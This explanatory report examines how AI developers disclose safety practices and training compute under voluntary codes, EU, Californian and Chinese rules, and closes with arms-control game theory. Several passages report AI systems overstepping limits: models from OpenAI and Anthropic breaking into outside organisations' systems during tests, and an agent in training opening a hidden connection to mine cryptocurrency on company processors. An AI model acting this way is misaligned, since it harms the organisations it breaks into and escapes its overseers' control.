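xAI is more open than most of the code's signatories about system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model before a user types anything. It publishes some of its prompts. OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not publish theirs, although both signed the transparency chapter that xAI rejected. xAI began publishing them in May 2025, after Grok had inserted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt, and publishing the prompts let people check for such changes.

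In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X, the social network on which Grok runs, after sexually explicit manipulated images appeared there. It acted under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The images were visible on X, so the public did not need xAI to report them.

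Outsiders may never learn of an incident inside a laboratory unless the company or a victim discloses it. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into a platform for programmers during security tests, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) also names Meta among the companies whose models were involved in hacking incidents.

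### DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot

Chinese developers publish technical reports on how their models work and perform, and often the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They publish much less about the models' dangers. The Future of Life Institute found that neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba had a published safety framework, and that their risk assessments offered reviewers "little to no substance". DeepSeek did publish a safety evaluation with its *Nature* paper on the R1 model in September 2025, eight months after releasing the model.

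The institute's reviewers considered Alibaba more open than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. They also credited it with properly addressing an incident in which an AI agent had acted without permission. This was probably a case that researchers working with Alibaba had described in a technical paper. An agent in training opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. Companies that have signed neither the EU code nor the Seoul commitments rarely publish such incident reports. According to Bloomberg, Alibaba launched its flagship model, Qwen4-Max, in November without releasing its weights. The institute's assessment does not cover that model because its evidence stops on 3 June 2026.

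Moonshot is not in the index. Its July 2025 technical report on Kimi K2 included a short section describing the company's attempts to trick the model into giving harmful answers and comparing the model with other open models. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), Moonshot said it had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October 2026, to limit misuse. The company said this had lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent.

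Moonshot's figures are useful because they show how little the precaution achieved. The previous model scored 33 per cent, so K3.1 Pro was far better at hacking even with the material removed from its training data. An announcement of "reduced cyber risk" without figures would have sounded better but told readers almost nothing. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, so anyone with enough computing power can now train the model further on the omitted material.

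### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. The institute's staff gathered public evidence and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside reviewers, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, then graded the companies in the domains they knew best. Reviewers were free to weight the indicators within a domain as they chose, and the institute averaged their grades.

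| Developer | EU code | Seoul commitments | Published safety framework | Information sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Yes | B+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Yes | B- | C |
| Google DeepMind | Signed | Signed | Yes | B- | C |
| Meta | Refused | Signed | Yes | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | Not signed | Signed | No | D | D- |
| Alibaba | Not signed | Not signed | No | D | D- |
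| xAI | Safety chapter only | Signed | Yes | D | F |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | Not signed | No | D- | F |
| Mistral | Signed | Signed | No | D- | F |

Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the survey, though xAI had answered earlier ones. Meta and Z.ai answered, although neither had signed the EU code. Some replies included facts that companies had not made public. For instance, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, but Meta described parts of its own in its reply, which the institute published. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that there had been little or no interest in taking part at first (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*).

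Three of the four companies that fully signed the EU code got a B- or better for information sharing, and no company outside the code did better than a D+. This gap may overstate how much less the outsiders disclose, because five of the domain's ten indicators record whether a company took part in specific initiatives: the EU code, the Seoul commitments, a G7 reporting scheme, the institute's own survey, and a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. A company that refuses codes can therefore lose marks for refusing them as well as for withholding information. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index avoids this problem by scoring only what developers disclose.

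Anthropic publishes both its system prompts and a document on how its models should behave. OpenAI publishes only the behaviour document, and xAI publishes only some of its prompts. The other six companies publish neither, including Google and Mistral, which signed the EU code in full.

### Mistral's last place

Mistral signed the EU code in full and made the Seoul commitments, yet it scored 0.33, below the 0.7 required for a D-. Nearly a year and a half after the Seoul deadline, it had not published a safety framework. The reviewers also considered it the most dismissive of the nine companies about the risks of advanced AI.

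Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open developers. It said that because its weights are public, businesses can add safety controls suited to their circumstances and outsiders can scrutinise the models. The complaint has some merit, because one indicator is whether a developer prevents customers from retraining a model to remove its safeguards, which a company that publishes its weights can hardly do. But open weights do not stop a company from publishing a safety framework or answering a survey.

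Mistral may also have told regulators more than it has told the public. If any of its models falls into the systemic-risk class, the company must send the AI Office a framework and a report on that model under the code. The reviewers could not see these filings, so Mistral could have received its failing grade even if it had submitted everything required.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies say and has to assume that their official reports are true. It also finds it hard to distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that says little about them. The reviewers disagreed about how to treat a lack of disclosure when they graded governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some found not much to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation against whistleblowers there.

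Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Reviewers more sceptical of those risks might have graded every firm more generously, but they would still have found that Meta had a framework and DeepSeek did not. The order of the lowest-scoring firms means less, since Z.ai and Alibaba are 0.01 apart and xAI missed a D- by 0.05. The institute's report lists OpenAI's score of 2.28 as a C in its table and a C+ in its text.

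### Laws that bind companies that did not sign

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025 (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*). Every developer that offers such a model in the EU must document it for regulators and for businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of systemic-risk models must also test them for dangers, protect them against theft, and report serious incidents to the authorities. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duties began. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

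Of these disclosures, the public is sure to see only the training summary, which is compulsory. Meta, which refused the voluntary code, has published a summary for Muse Image, an image generator it put on the EU market in July 2026. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) follows the Commission's template, in which a developer names the kinds of data it used and gives a size range for each.

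When Meta launched Muse Wonder, it did not say whether it would publish the weights. Constantin (2026) notes in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that this choice determines how the company files in Europe. The EU AI Act exempts developers of open models from some of the documentation, but the news site Arab48 (2026), drawing on the Commission's guidance, explains that the exemption does not cover systemic-risk models. Muse Wonder is probably one of these, in which case publishing the weights would not spare Meta much paperwork.

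California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish more than the EU does. It applies to developers of models above a certain training compute, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and security details but must describe what they removed and why. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The office keeps individual reports confidential and will publish anonymised summaries from 2027.

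New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles the Californian law but gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 goes further in one respect by requiring independent audits.

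Because of these laws, the documents that Meta and xAI published in 2026 are weaker evidence of what the companies disclose by choice than those from 2025. The Future of Life Institute noticed that both companies, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. California would have required Meta to publish much of its card for Muse Wonder anyway. In 2025, xAI released a flagship model six weeks before its system card.

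### What regulators have enforced

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One went to developers, including some of the most advanced, and covered safety, security and outside evaluation. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not taken part in informal talks with the office and had apparently not published training summaries, a year after these became compulsory for new models.

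Mätzler reports that the office now expects developers to have signed the code or to have complied with its three chapters in another way. The office therefore uses the code to assess even companies that rejected it. The Commission has not named the recipients of the requests, so it is unknown whether Meta or DeepSeek received one. Some recipients were Chinese, according to Arab48, and the Commission was still reviewing the answers in October.

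The first companies to face formal investigations will probably be OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories. The Commission plans to investigate the hacking incidents they disclosed in July and may begin in December or January, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the Commission received the companies' latest answers on 24 November and has not penalised either. An investigation may well be justified, since the models broke into other organisations' systems. But when regulators pursue the incidents companies disclose and have no way to find the ones they conceal, every developer has a reason to disclose less.

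*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that campaigners have urged European leaders to support full enforcement. The Commission also has to consider the US government, because Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, which run up to $1 million per violation. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied it. The group could make the accusation because OpenAI had published both the framework and the model's risk rating, and such an accusation is harder to make against a company that has published no framework.

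### What Chinese developers file with the state

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot disclose more to their own government than to the public. Since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion has had to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The Future of Life Institute's briefing to its reviewers on Chinese law also lists duties to label AI-generated content and keep records of training data sources. Penalties under the applicable Chinese laws can reach 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of turnover, and the authorities can suspend a service.

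A national standard sets out how to carry out the security assessment. It is formally voluntary, but regulators use it to judge whether a company has met its binding duties. The standard builds on a 2024 document that told companies to prepare at least 2,000 test questions and another 500 that the model should refuse, and to make sure the model refused at least 95 per cent of the second set. The regulator publishes the names of services that have completed the process but not their test results.

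The institute suggests that Chinese companies make fewer voluntary commitments partly because they deal with regulators this way. Their public silence is therefore not proof that nobody has checked their models. But the filings mainly cover political content, discrimination, privacy and other legal violations. As of June 2026, no binding national rule in China specifically addressed the catastrophic risks covered by the Seoul commitments and SB 53, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control. A Chinese developer could therefore file everything the state requires without disclosing what its model can do in those areas.

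## What is disclosed about large training runs?

Chinese developers' filings to the state mainly cover a model's training data and its answers. American and European lawmakers have also been interested in training compute, measured in operations, because a developer can estimate it before there is a model to test. Few developers publish the figure, but some disclose enough other facts for readers to calculate it. Several of the most forthcoming have been companies outside the EU's code.

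### What a developer could report

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checks for nine facts about a company's computing, including the hardware, the number of operations, the energy consumed and how the company divides its computing power among different uses. A full account of a training run would also give its duration, cost and amount of data.

Outsiders can often work out one of these figures from the others. The number of chips multiplied by the duration of the run gives chip-hours. Chip-hours multiplied by an hourly price give a rough cost, and multiplied by the chips' working speed they give the total number of operations. A developer that wants to keep that total secret therefore has to withhold several facts at once.

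OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training compute or data, and cited competition and safety as the reasons. Sam Altman, the chief executive, later said only that training had cost more than $100 million. In 2024 several other companies told researchers for the Foundation Model Transparency Index how many operations they had used to train their flagship models, but by 2025 training compute was again among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. In 2024 the Israeli developer AI21 Labs reported 6 × 10²³ operations, between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, and carbon emissions of 2 to 300 tonnes, but it reported none of these figures a year later.

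The table lists some of the most and least detailed disclosures since then. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Developer and model | Operations | Chips and time | Training data | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | Readers can calculate them | 2,048 chips; 2.8 million chip-hours | 14.8 trillion tokens | $5.6 million at an assumed rental price |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Up to 16,384 chips; 30.8 million chip-hours | 15.6 trillion tokens | Not given |
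| Moonshot, Kimi K2 (2025) | Readers can calculate them | Type of chip only | 15.5 trillion tokens | Not given |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-Max (2025) | Not given | Not given | 36 trillion tokens | Not given |
| xAI, Grok 4 (2025) | Only multiples of earlier models | A cluster of 200,000 chips; no chip-hours | Not given | Not given |
| Anthropic, most Claude models of 2026 | Under 10²⁶ | Not given | Not given | Not given |

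Anthropic signed the EU code in full but discloses less in the table than DeepSeek, Moonshot or Meta, none of which signed. The code probably has little to do with this difference. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Meta released the weights of these models, so anyone could count the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and they wrote technical papers for the researchers who would use the models. Signatories to the code report their compute figures to regulators, so signing doesn't make those figures public.

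xAI's announcements show how a developer can seem open about compute without disclosing much. It said that it had trained Grok 3 with ten times the compute of its previous model, but a multiple is useful only to someone who knows the original number.

### What DeepSeek's cost figure covers

DeepSeek's December 2024 paper on V3 gives an unusually clear breakdown of the computing time used to train the model. The main training took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. Teaching the model to handle longer documents took another 119,000 chip-hours, and the final tuning took 5,000. DeepSeek multiplied the total of 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour and got $5.576 million.

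According to the paper, this sum covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. It also leaves out salaries and the price of buying the chips, which for 2,048 of them would have been tens of millions of dollars. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and the hedge fund behind it had spent about $1.6 billion on servers altogether. Many news reports treated the smaller sum as the price of building a model to rival the American ones. On 27 January 2025, as investors grew alarmed, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value.

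The $5.6 million is therefore a reasonable estimate of what it would cost to rent the hardware for the final run if one already knew exactly what to do, but a poor estimate of what a competitor would have to spend to reach the same point.

DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in September 2025 that training its reasoning model, R1, cost $294,000 and used 512 H800 chips. This figure covers only the additional training that turned V3, a finished model, into R1. The full cost also includes the $5.6 million reported for V3 and everything DeepSeek left out of that figure.

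### An estimate from a developer's report

Analysts have a standard rule for estimating training compute from a technical paper. For each token of training data, a model performs about six operations per parameter. Two of them produce a prediction, and the other four work out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, so the calculation is:

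6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

This is about a third of the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU's strictest rules begin. An analyst who mistakenly used all 671 billion parameters would get about 6 × 10²⁵, which is eighteen times too high and well over the EU threshold. One missing fact can therefore spoil an estimate. Alibaba said that Qwen3-Max had more than a trillion parameters but not how many it used at a time, so its figure of 36 trillion tokens is of little help in estimating the total operations.

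The rule of six gives a slightly low estimate for V3 because it leaves out some of the computation used to compare tokens with one another. In a later paper on the model's hardware, DeepSeek reported 250 billion operations per token, compared with 222 billion under the rule. Using DeepSeek's figure raises the total to 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations.

DeepSeek's reported chip-hours are consistent with this estimate. If 2.664 million chip-hours produced 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, each chip averaged about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. That is roughly 35 per cent of the chip's nominal speed in the 16-bit arithmetic then standard for training, an ordinary result for a large run. (DeepSeek did much of the work in faster 8-bit arithmetic, so it used a smaller share of the chips' theoretical capacity.) This consistency doesn't verify the estimate, because DeepSeek supplied both the token count and the chip-hours.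 Outsiders can confirm the parameter count from the published weights, but not how much text the company used.

### An estimate from hardware

When a developer publishes nothing useful about a model, analysts start from the chips. Suppose that a company has 100,000 chips, each with a nominal speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and runs them for 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so analysts assume that they achieve perhaps 35 per cent of their nominal speed. The total is then:

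100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7.8 million ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations

Every input is uncertain, and the errors multiply. If the company really used 200,000 chips for 180 days, twice the analyst's estimate of each, the true total is four times the analyst's, about 1.1 × 10²⁷. If it used 50,000 chips for 45 days, half of each estimate, the total falls to 6.8 × 10²⁵. Being wrong by a factor of two on both inputs therefore produces a sixteenfold range, which includes the 10²⁶ threshold used in American rules.

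Leaks can narrow the range. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data analysed by SemiAnalysis suggested that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. These chips are about a third as fast as the ones in the example. If the leak is accurate and the chips ran at 35 per cent of nominal speed, the run would have taken a little over 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

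Estimating a model's training compute by extrapolating from older models is even riskier. Each new GPT model had been roughly a hundred times larger than the last. That trend would have put GPT-5 at about 10²⁷ operations for pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of training runs, concluded instead that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor. By June 2025 Epoch had identified more than 30 models that it believed had exceeded 10²⁵ operations. It had to rely on estimates because many of the developers had not published totals.

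### Anthropic's figures of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic gave outsiders a rare chance to test such estimates. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many considerably fewer, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. Kaplan added that public estimates had typically been too high, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish made the same point that day.

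This comparison suggests that the hardware estimate above is too high. At the same speeds, 100,000 chips would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 33 days, and about 37,000 chips would reach it in 90. An analyst who assumes that a developer uses an entire giant cluster for one three-month run will therefore overestimate the compute used for most recent Claude models. Satellite images may show roughly how many chips a site can hold, but not how many the company has assigned to one run.

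There were already reasons to doubt that assumption. Epoch's Josh You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and told Transformer that tying up half of them for three months would be "pretty irresponsible", because the company also needs chips to serve its customers and run experiments. Kaplan's statement does not discredit estimates based on a developer's own account of a run, such as the one for DeepSeek-V3.

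Anthropic disclosed a ceiling, as Britain does for its warheads. The statement covers "most" models without naming them, and a model under 10²⁶ operations could have used 9 × 10²⁵ or a tenth of that. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, observed that the statement is compatible with the largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶. Readers therefore can't tell from it how far any particular outside estimate was wrong. backslashN also reported a clarification from McCandlish that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model improves by trial and error, so Anthropic did not get under the ceiling by leaving that stage out.

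Anthropic says it trained most of this year's Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, a popular legal threshold. No outsider has checked the claim, and it makes Anthropic's engineers look good. But Anthropic is also telling regulators that the threshold would miss most of its models, which it seems unlikely to have invented. Laboratories usually keep such numbers from competitors, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing this one had a downside, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

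### Loss figures in place of compute

Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had published figures for a different measure of its training runs, the pretraining loss of its models going back to GPT-3.5 (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average of −log *p* over many tokens, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2.

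On OpenAI's main test set, the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and has since dropped below 0.8. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out one internal model. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, a sevenfold acceleration that outsiders could not have learned about from product launches alone.

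OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to AI doing the research, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. It did not say how much each contributed, and outsiders still do not know how much came from larger training runs. A loss curve does not show how much compute was used, because a developer can reach a lower loss by using more operations or by using the same number more efficiently.

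In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) answered Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. Readers cannot directly compare it with OpenAI's curve. OpenAI measured its loss on text from its own codebase, which outsiders do not have, and Pachocki conceded that laboratories use different test sets and training data, as Mint's *Explained* reported.

The figures also leave out much of what happens after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a loss of about 0.90, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of general ability that Anthropic uses. The near-identical losses suggest that OpenAI built all three on the same or very similar pretrained models and that later training accounts for the difference in scores. Judged by loss alone, GPT-4.5 would be the strongest of the four, with a loss of 0.876, but it scores 137, below o1 and o3.

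### Rules that require reports to governments

Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first American reporting threshold. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department if they were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Companies also had to report how they protected the model from theft and how it performed in safety tests. Owners of large computing clusters had to report the location and capacity of any cluster with a nominal speed above 10²⁰ operations a second, which is the speed of the 100,000 chips in the example.

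None of this reporting was public. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making it quarterly, but the rule never became final, and Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025.

The European Union set its threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than that poses systemic risk, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. The Act also requires these developers to document compute, training time and energy use for regulators. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models, but a listing does not disclose a model's compute, since the Commission can also designate models below the threshold for other reasons.

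The public summary of training data that European law requires is too coarse to help much in estimating the size of a training run. Its template puts all text collections above 10 trillion tokens in one category. DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens and Qwen3-Max's 36 trillion would both fall into it, although the difference changes an estimate of operations by a factor of nearly two and a half. DeepSeek's voluntary paper is therefore more informative about the size of a run than the compulsory summary.

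California's SB 53 returned to a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, counting later tuning as well as the original training run. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold must publish its safety documents but does not have to publish the number of operations. Companies also publish reports on smaller models, so readers cannot infer from a report's existence that a model crossed the threshold.

Kaplan and McCandlish's figures suggest that most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below California's threshold. McCandlish argued that such a threshold can miss capable models, and said that relying on it had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside the rules. Anthropic supported 10²⁶ as a starting point when California was debating the law. Since June 2026 it has asked for 10²⁵ in rules for large developers. According to IT之家, McCandlish thinks the change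 might affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than they do, although it cannot see their data.

A lower threshold would bring more models under the law, but the public might still learn nothing about their compute. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe the California law as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and say that how well it works will depend partly on which companies it covers.

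### Compute that developers use to automate research

A threshold for single training runs also does not cover the computing power a company uses to have AI do its research. In November 2026 a panel of four experts advising California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended that developers disclose that amount, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The legislature could take up the idea as early as 7 December.

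Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that SB 53 requires quarterly summaries of the risks from models used inside a company, and that the EU code calls for an account of how a company has used a model to develop others. Neither specifies which facts about internal use the company must report. They suggest that developers state what share of their internal computing goes to the models that do privileged work such as research. Because this figure could alert competitors to a new pretraining run long before release, they would let companies publish only a rounded summary and give the chip-hours to regulators or trusted outsiders.

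Anthropic reported in September that 6 per cent of the computing power it spent on AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July had gone to safety work, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Safety work's share was 12 per cent among the research tasks that AI agents directed. Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development. These figures help readers compare priorities, and would help more if Anthropic published them for other weeks, but they do not show how many chips the safety work used.

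An outside reviewer can sometimes see the numbers behind the shares. Anthropic gave METR, a Berkeley non-profit that studies the abilities of AI models, access to internal data and staff. METR concluded in November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic then redacted much of the published report. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

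### What the proposals to slow AI down would make firms reveal

Companies currently publish risk assessments mostly when they release a model, after the training run is over. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed federal legislation that would require companies to assess risks before each new training run and again before using the model internally. It would also require them to report serious incidents publicly and give independent assessors the same access as employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

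In that summary, only the incident reports are clearly meant for the public. A regulator would presumably learn of a large run before it began, but the company might never have to announce the run's size. Amodei also wants a legal wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new frontier model to build the next one. Enforcing the wait would require someone outside the company to know when the model finished training, which developers rarely disclose now.

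Anthropic's own delay shows why the dates matter. Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the run start, so Anthropic is the only source for both the plan and the delay. The objection is fair, but the post also gives some evidence that the delay is real. In its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, Anthropic had already told investors that it had chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". False statements in a prospectus carry legal penalties, so even the post accepts that Anthropic moved something.

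A few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, published a plan that proposed adjustable limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. To show that it had stayed within such a limit, a company would have to disclose some measurement of its models. Pachocki had already suggested perplexity, among other measures. He also wanted developers to agree on transparency standards for testing models before their first use.

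Companies that adopted this plan would have to disclose their loss on a test that others accept, probably to one another as well as to a regulator. They would also have to show that they can monitor their models well enough to go past the limit. They would not need to disclose chips, cost or operations. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but thinks loss alone is inadequate, partly because it depends only on pretraining.

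### What governments say about their own runs

Publicly funded laboratories can be as open as DeepSeek when they intend to give a model away. Swiss universities released Apertus in September 2025 and disclosed that its larger version had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The rule of six gives about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Abu Dhabi's state-funded Technology Innovation Institute reported that Falcon 180B, released in 2023, was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens using up to 4,096 chips. The same rule gives about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Both runs were below the European threshold, and neither developer had military secrets to protect.

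Governments do not publish comparable figures for models they train or adapt for armies and intelligence agencies. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and Biden's order collected reports from companies but did not commit the government to publish anything about its own training. Armed forces also buy much of their AI from companies, as the Pentagon did with Claude. In those cases the public may learn a little about the original training run from the developer, but not whether the military trained the model further on classified data.

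The United States announces some of its hardware. In October 2025 the Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories as well as civilian ones, said it would build a computer called Solstice with 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips at Argonne National Laboratory. A training run that used the whole machine for 90 days would probably exceed 10²⁶ operations. California probably could not compel a federal department to report such a run.

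## Why do outsiders publish so little?

Governments and companies usually justify withholding information in a sentence or two, with governments citing security and companies citing competition. These explanations are hard to judge because an organisation hiding a failure would say much the same. Political scientists have analysed more carefully what a state loses by being open, mostly while trying to explain why rivals so rarely agree to limit their weapons.

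Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that two rivals could save the cost of an arms race by agreeing to the outcome it would have forced on them. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat. A state could remove that fear by admitting enough inspectors, but Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse because inspectors also learn things that would help an attacker, a problem known as the transparency–security trade-off.

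### Deals without inspections

In the model, state A monitors and state B might arm. In each period, A either takes costly action against B, such as an attack or a military build-up of its own, or offers B a share of whatever they dispute. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If B accepts, it can still spend money on new weapons. Everyone can see a successful attempt to arm, but A might miss one that has not yet succeeded.

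If B stays closed, A has to rely on spies and national technical means. A deal can survive on these alone if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat. Trying to arm for one period costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. *W* is what a conflict would be worth to B once it had the new weapons, and *V* is what B gets if the deal collapses before it has them. The discount factor δ, which is below 1, reduces the value of gains that arrive a period later.

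On the left, *S* is the surplus, the value the two states save by avoiding conflict or arming. It is also the most A can offer B for complying. The chance that A detects a failed attempt to arm is τ. B loses its reward if it succeeds in arming or if it fails and A notices, and the square bracket adds these two chances.

Suppose δ = 0.9, λ = 0.1, *k* = 0.2, *S* = 2 and *W* − *V* = 8. The temptation is −0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 8, or 0.52. The left-hand side is 0.18 + 1.62τ, so the deal holds if τ is at least 0.34 ÷ 1.62, or about 21 per cent. The deal can hold even if A misses most individual attempts, because B would need ten periods on average to succeed and A would probably catch it first. If B could arm twice as fast, with λ = 0.2, A would need to detect about 61 per cent of attempts.

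This is why Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than equally powerful cyber weapons. A battleship takes years to build and is easy to tell apart from a civilian ship.

### When inspections reveal too much

If A's own intelligence is too weak, B can raise τ by admitting inspectors or reporting information. The same inequality must then hold at the higher τ, with *S* and *V* adjusted for any advantage that openness gives A. A deal must also satisfy a further condition:

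1 + δWᴬ − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Here *Wᴬ* is the value to A of a conflict with B after B has opened up, while *V* keeps its earlier value because B would have closed itself again. The right-hand side is everything the two states have to share, now and in the future, if one unit is at stake in each period. The 1 on the left is the current period's unit, and the rest is what each state could get by breaking the deal. A could attack next period, using what its inspectors had learned, and B could expel the inspectors and try to arm. If the left-hand side is larger, no offer can keep both states in the deal.

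As in the earlier example, suppose that δ = 0.9 and the total to share is 10. A conflict today would be worth 7 to A and 1 to B, and new weapons would raise B's value from conflict to 9. The condition becomes 2.42 + 0.9*Wᴬ* ≤ 10, so inspections must not raise A's value from conflict above about 8.4.

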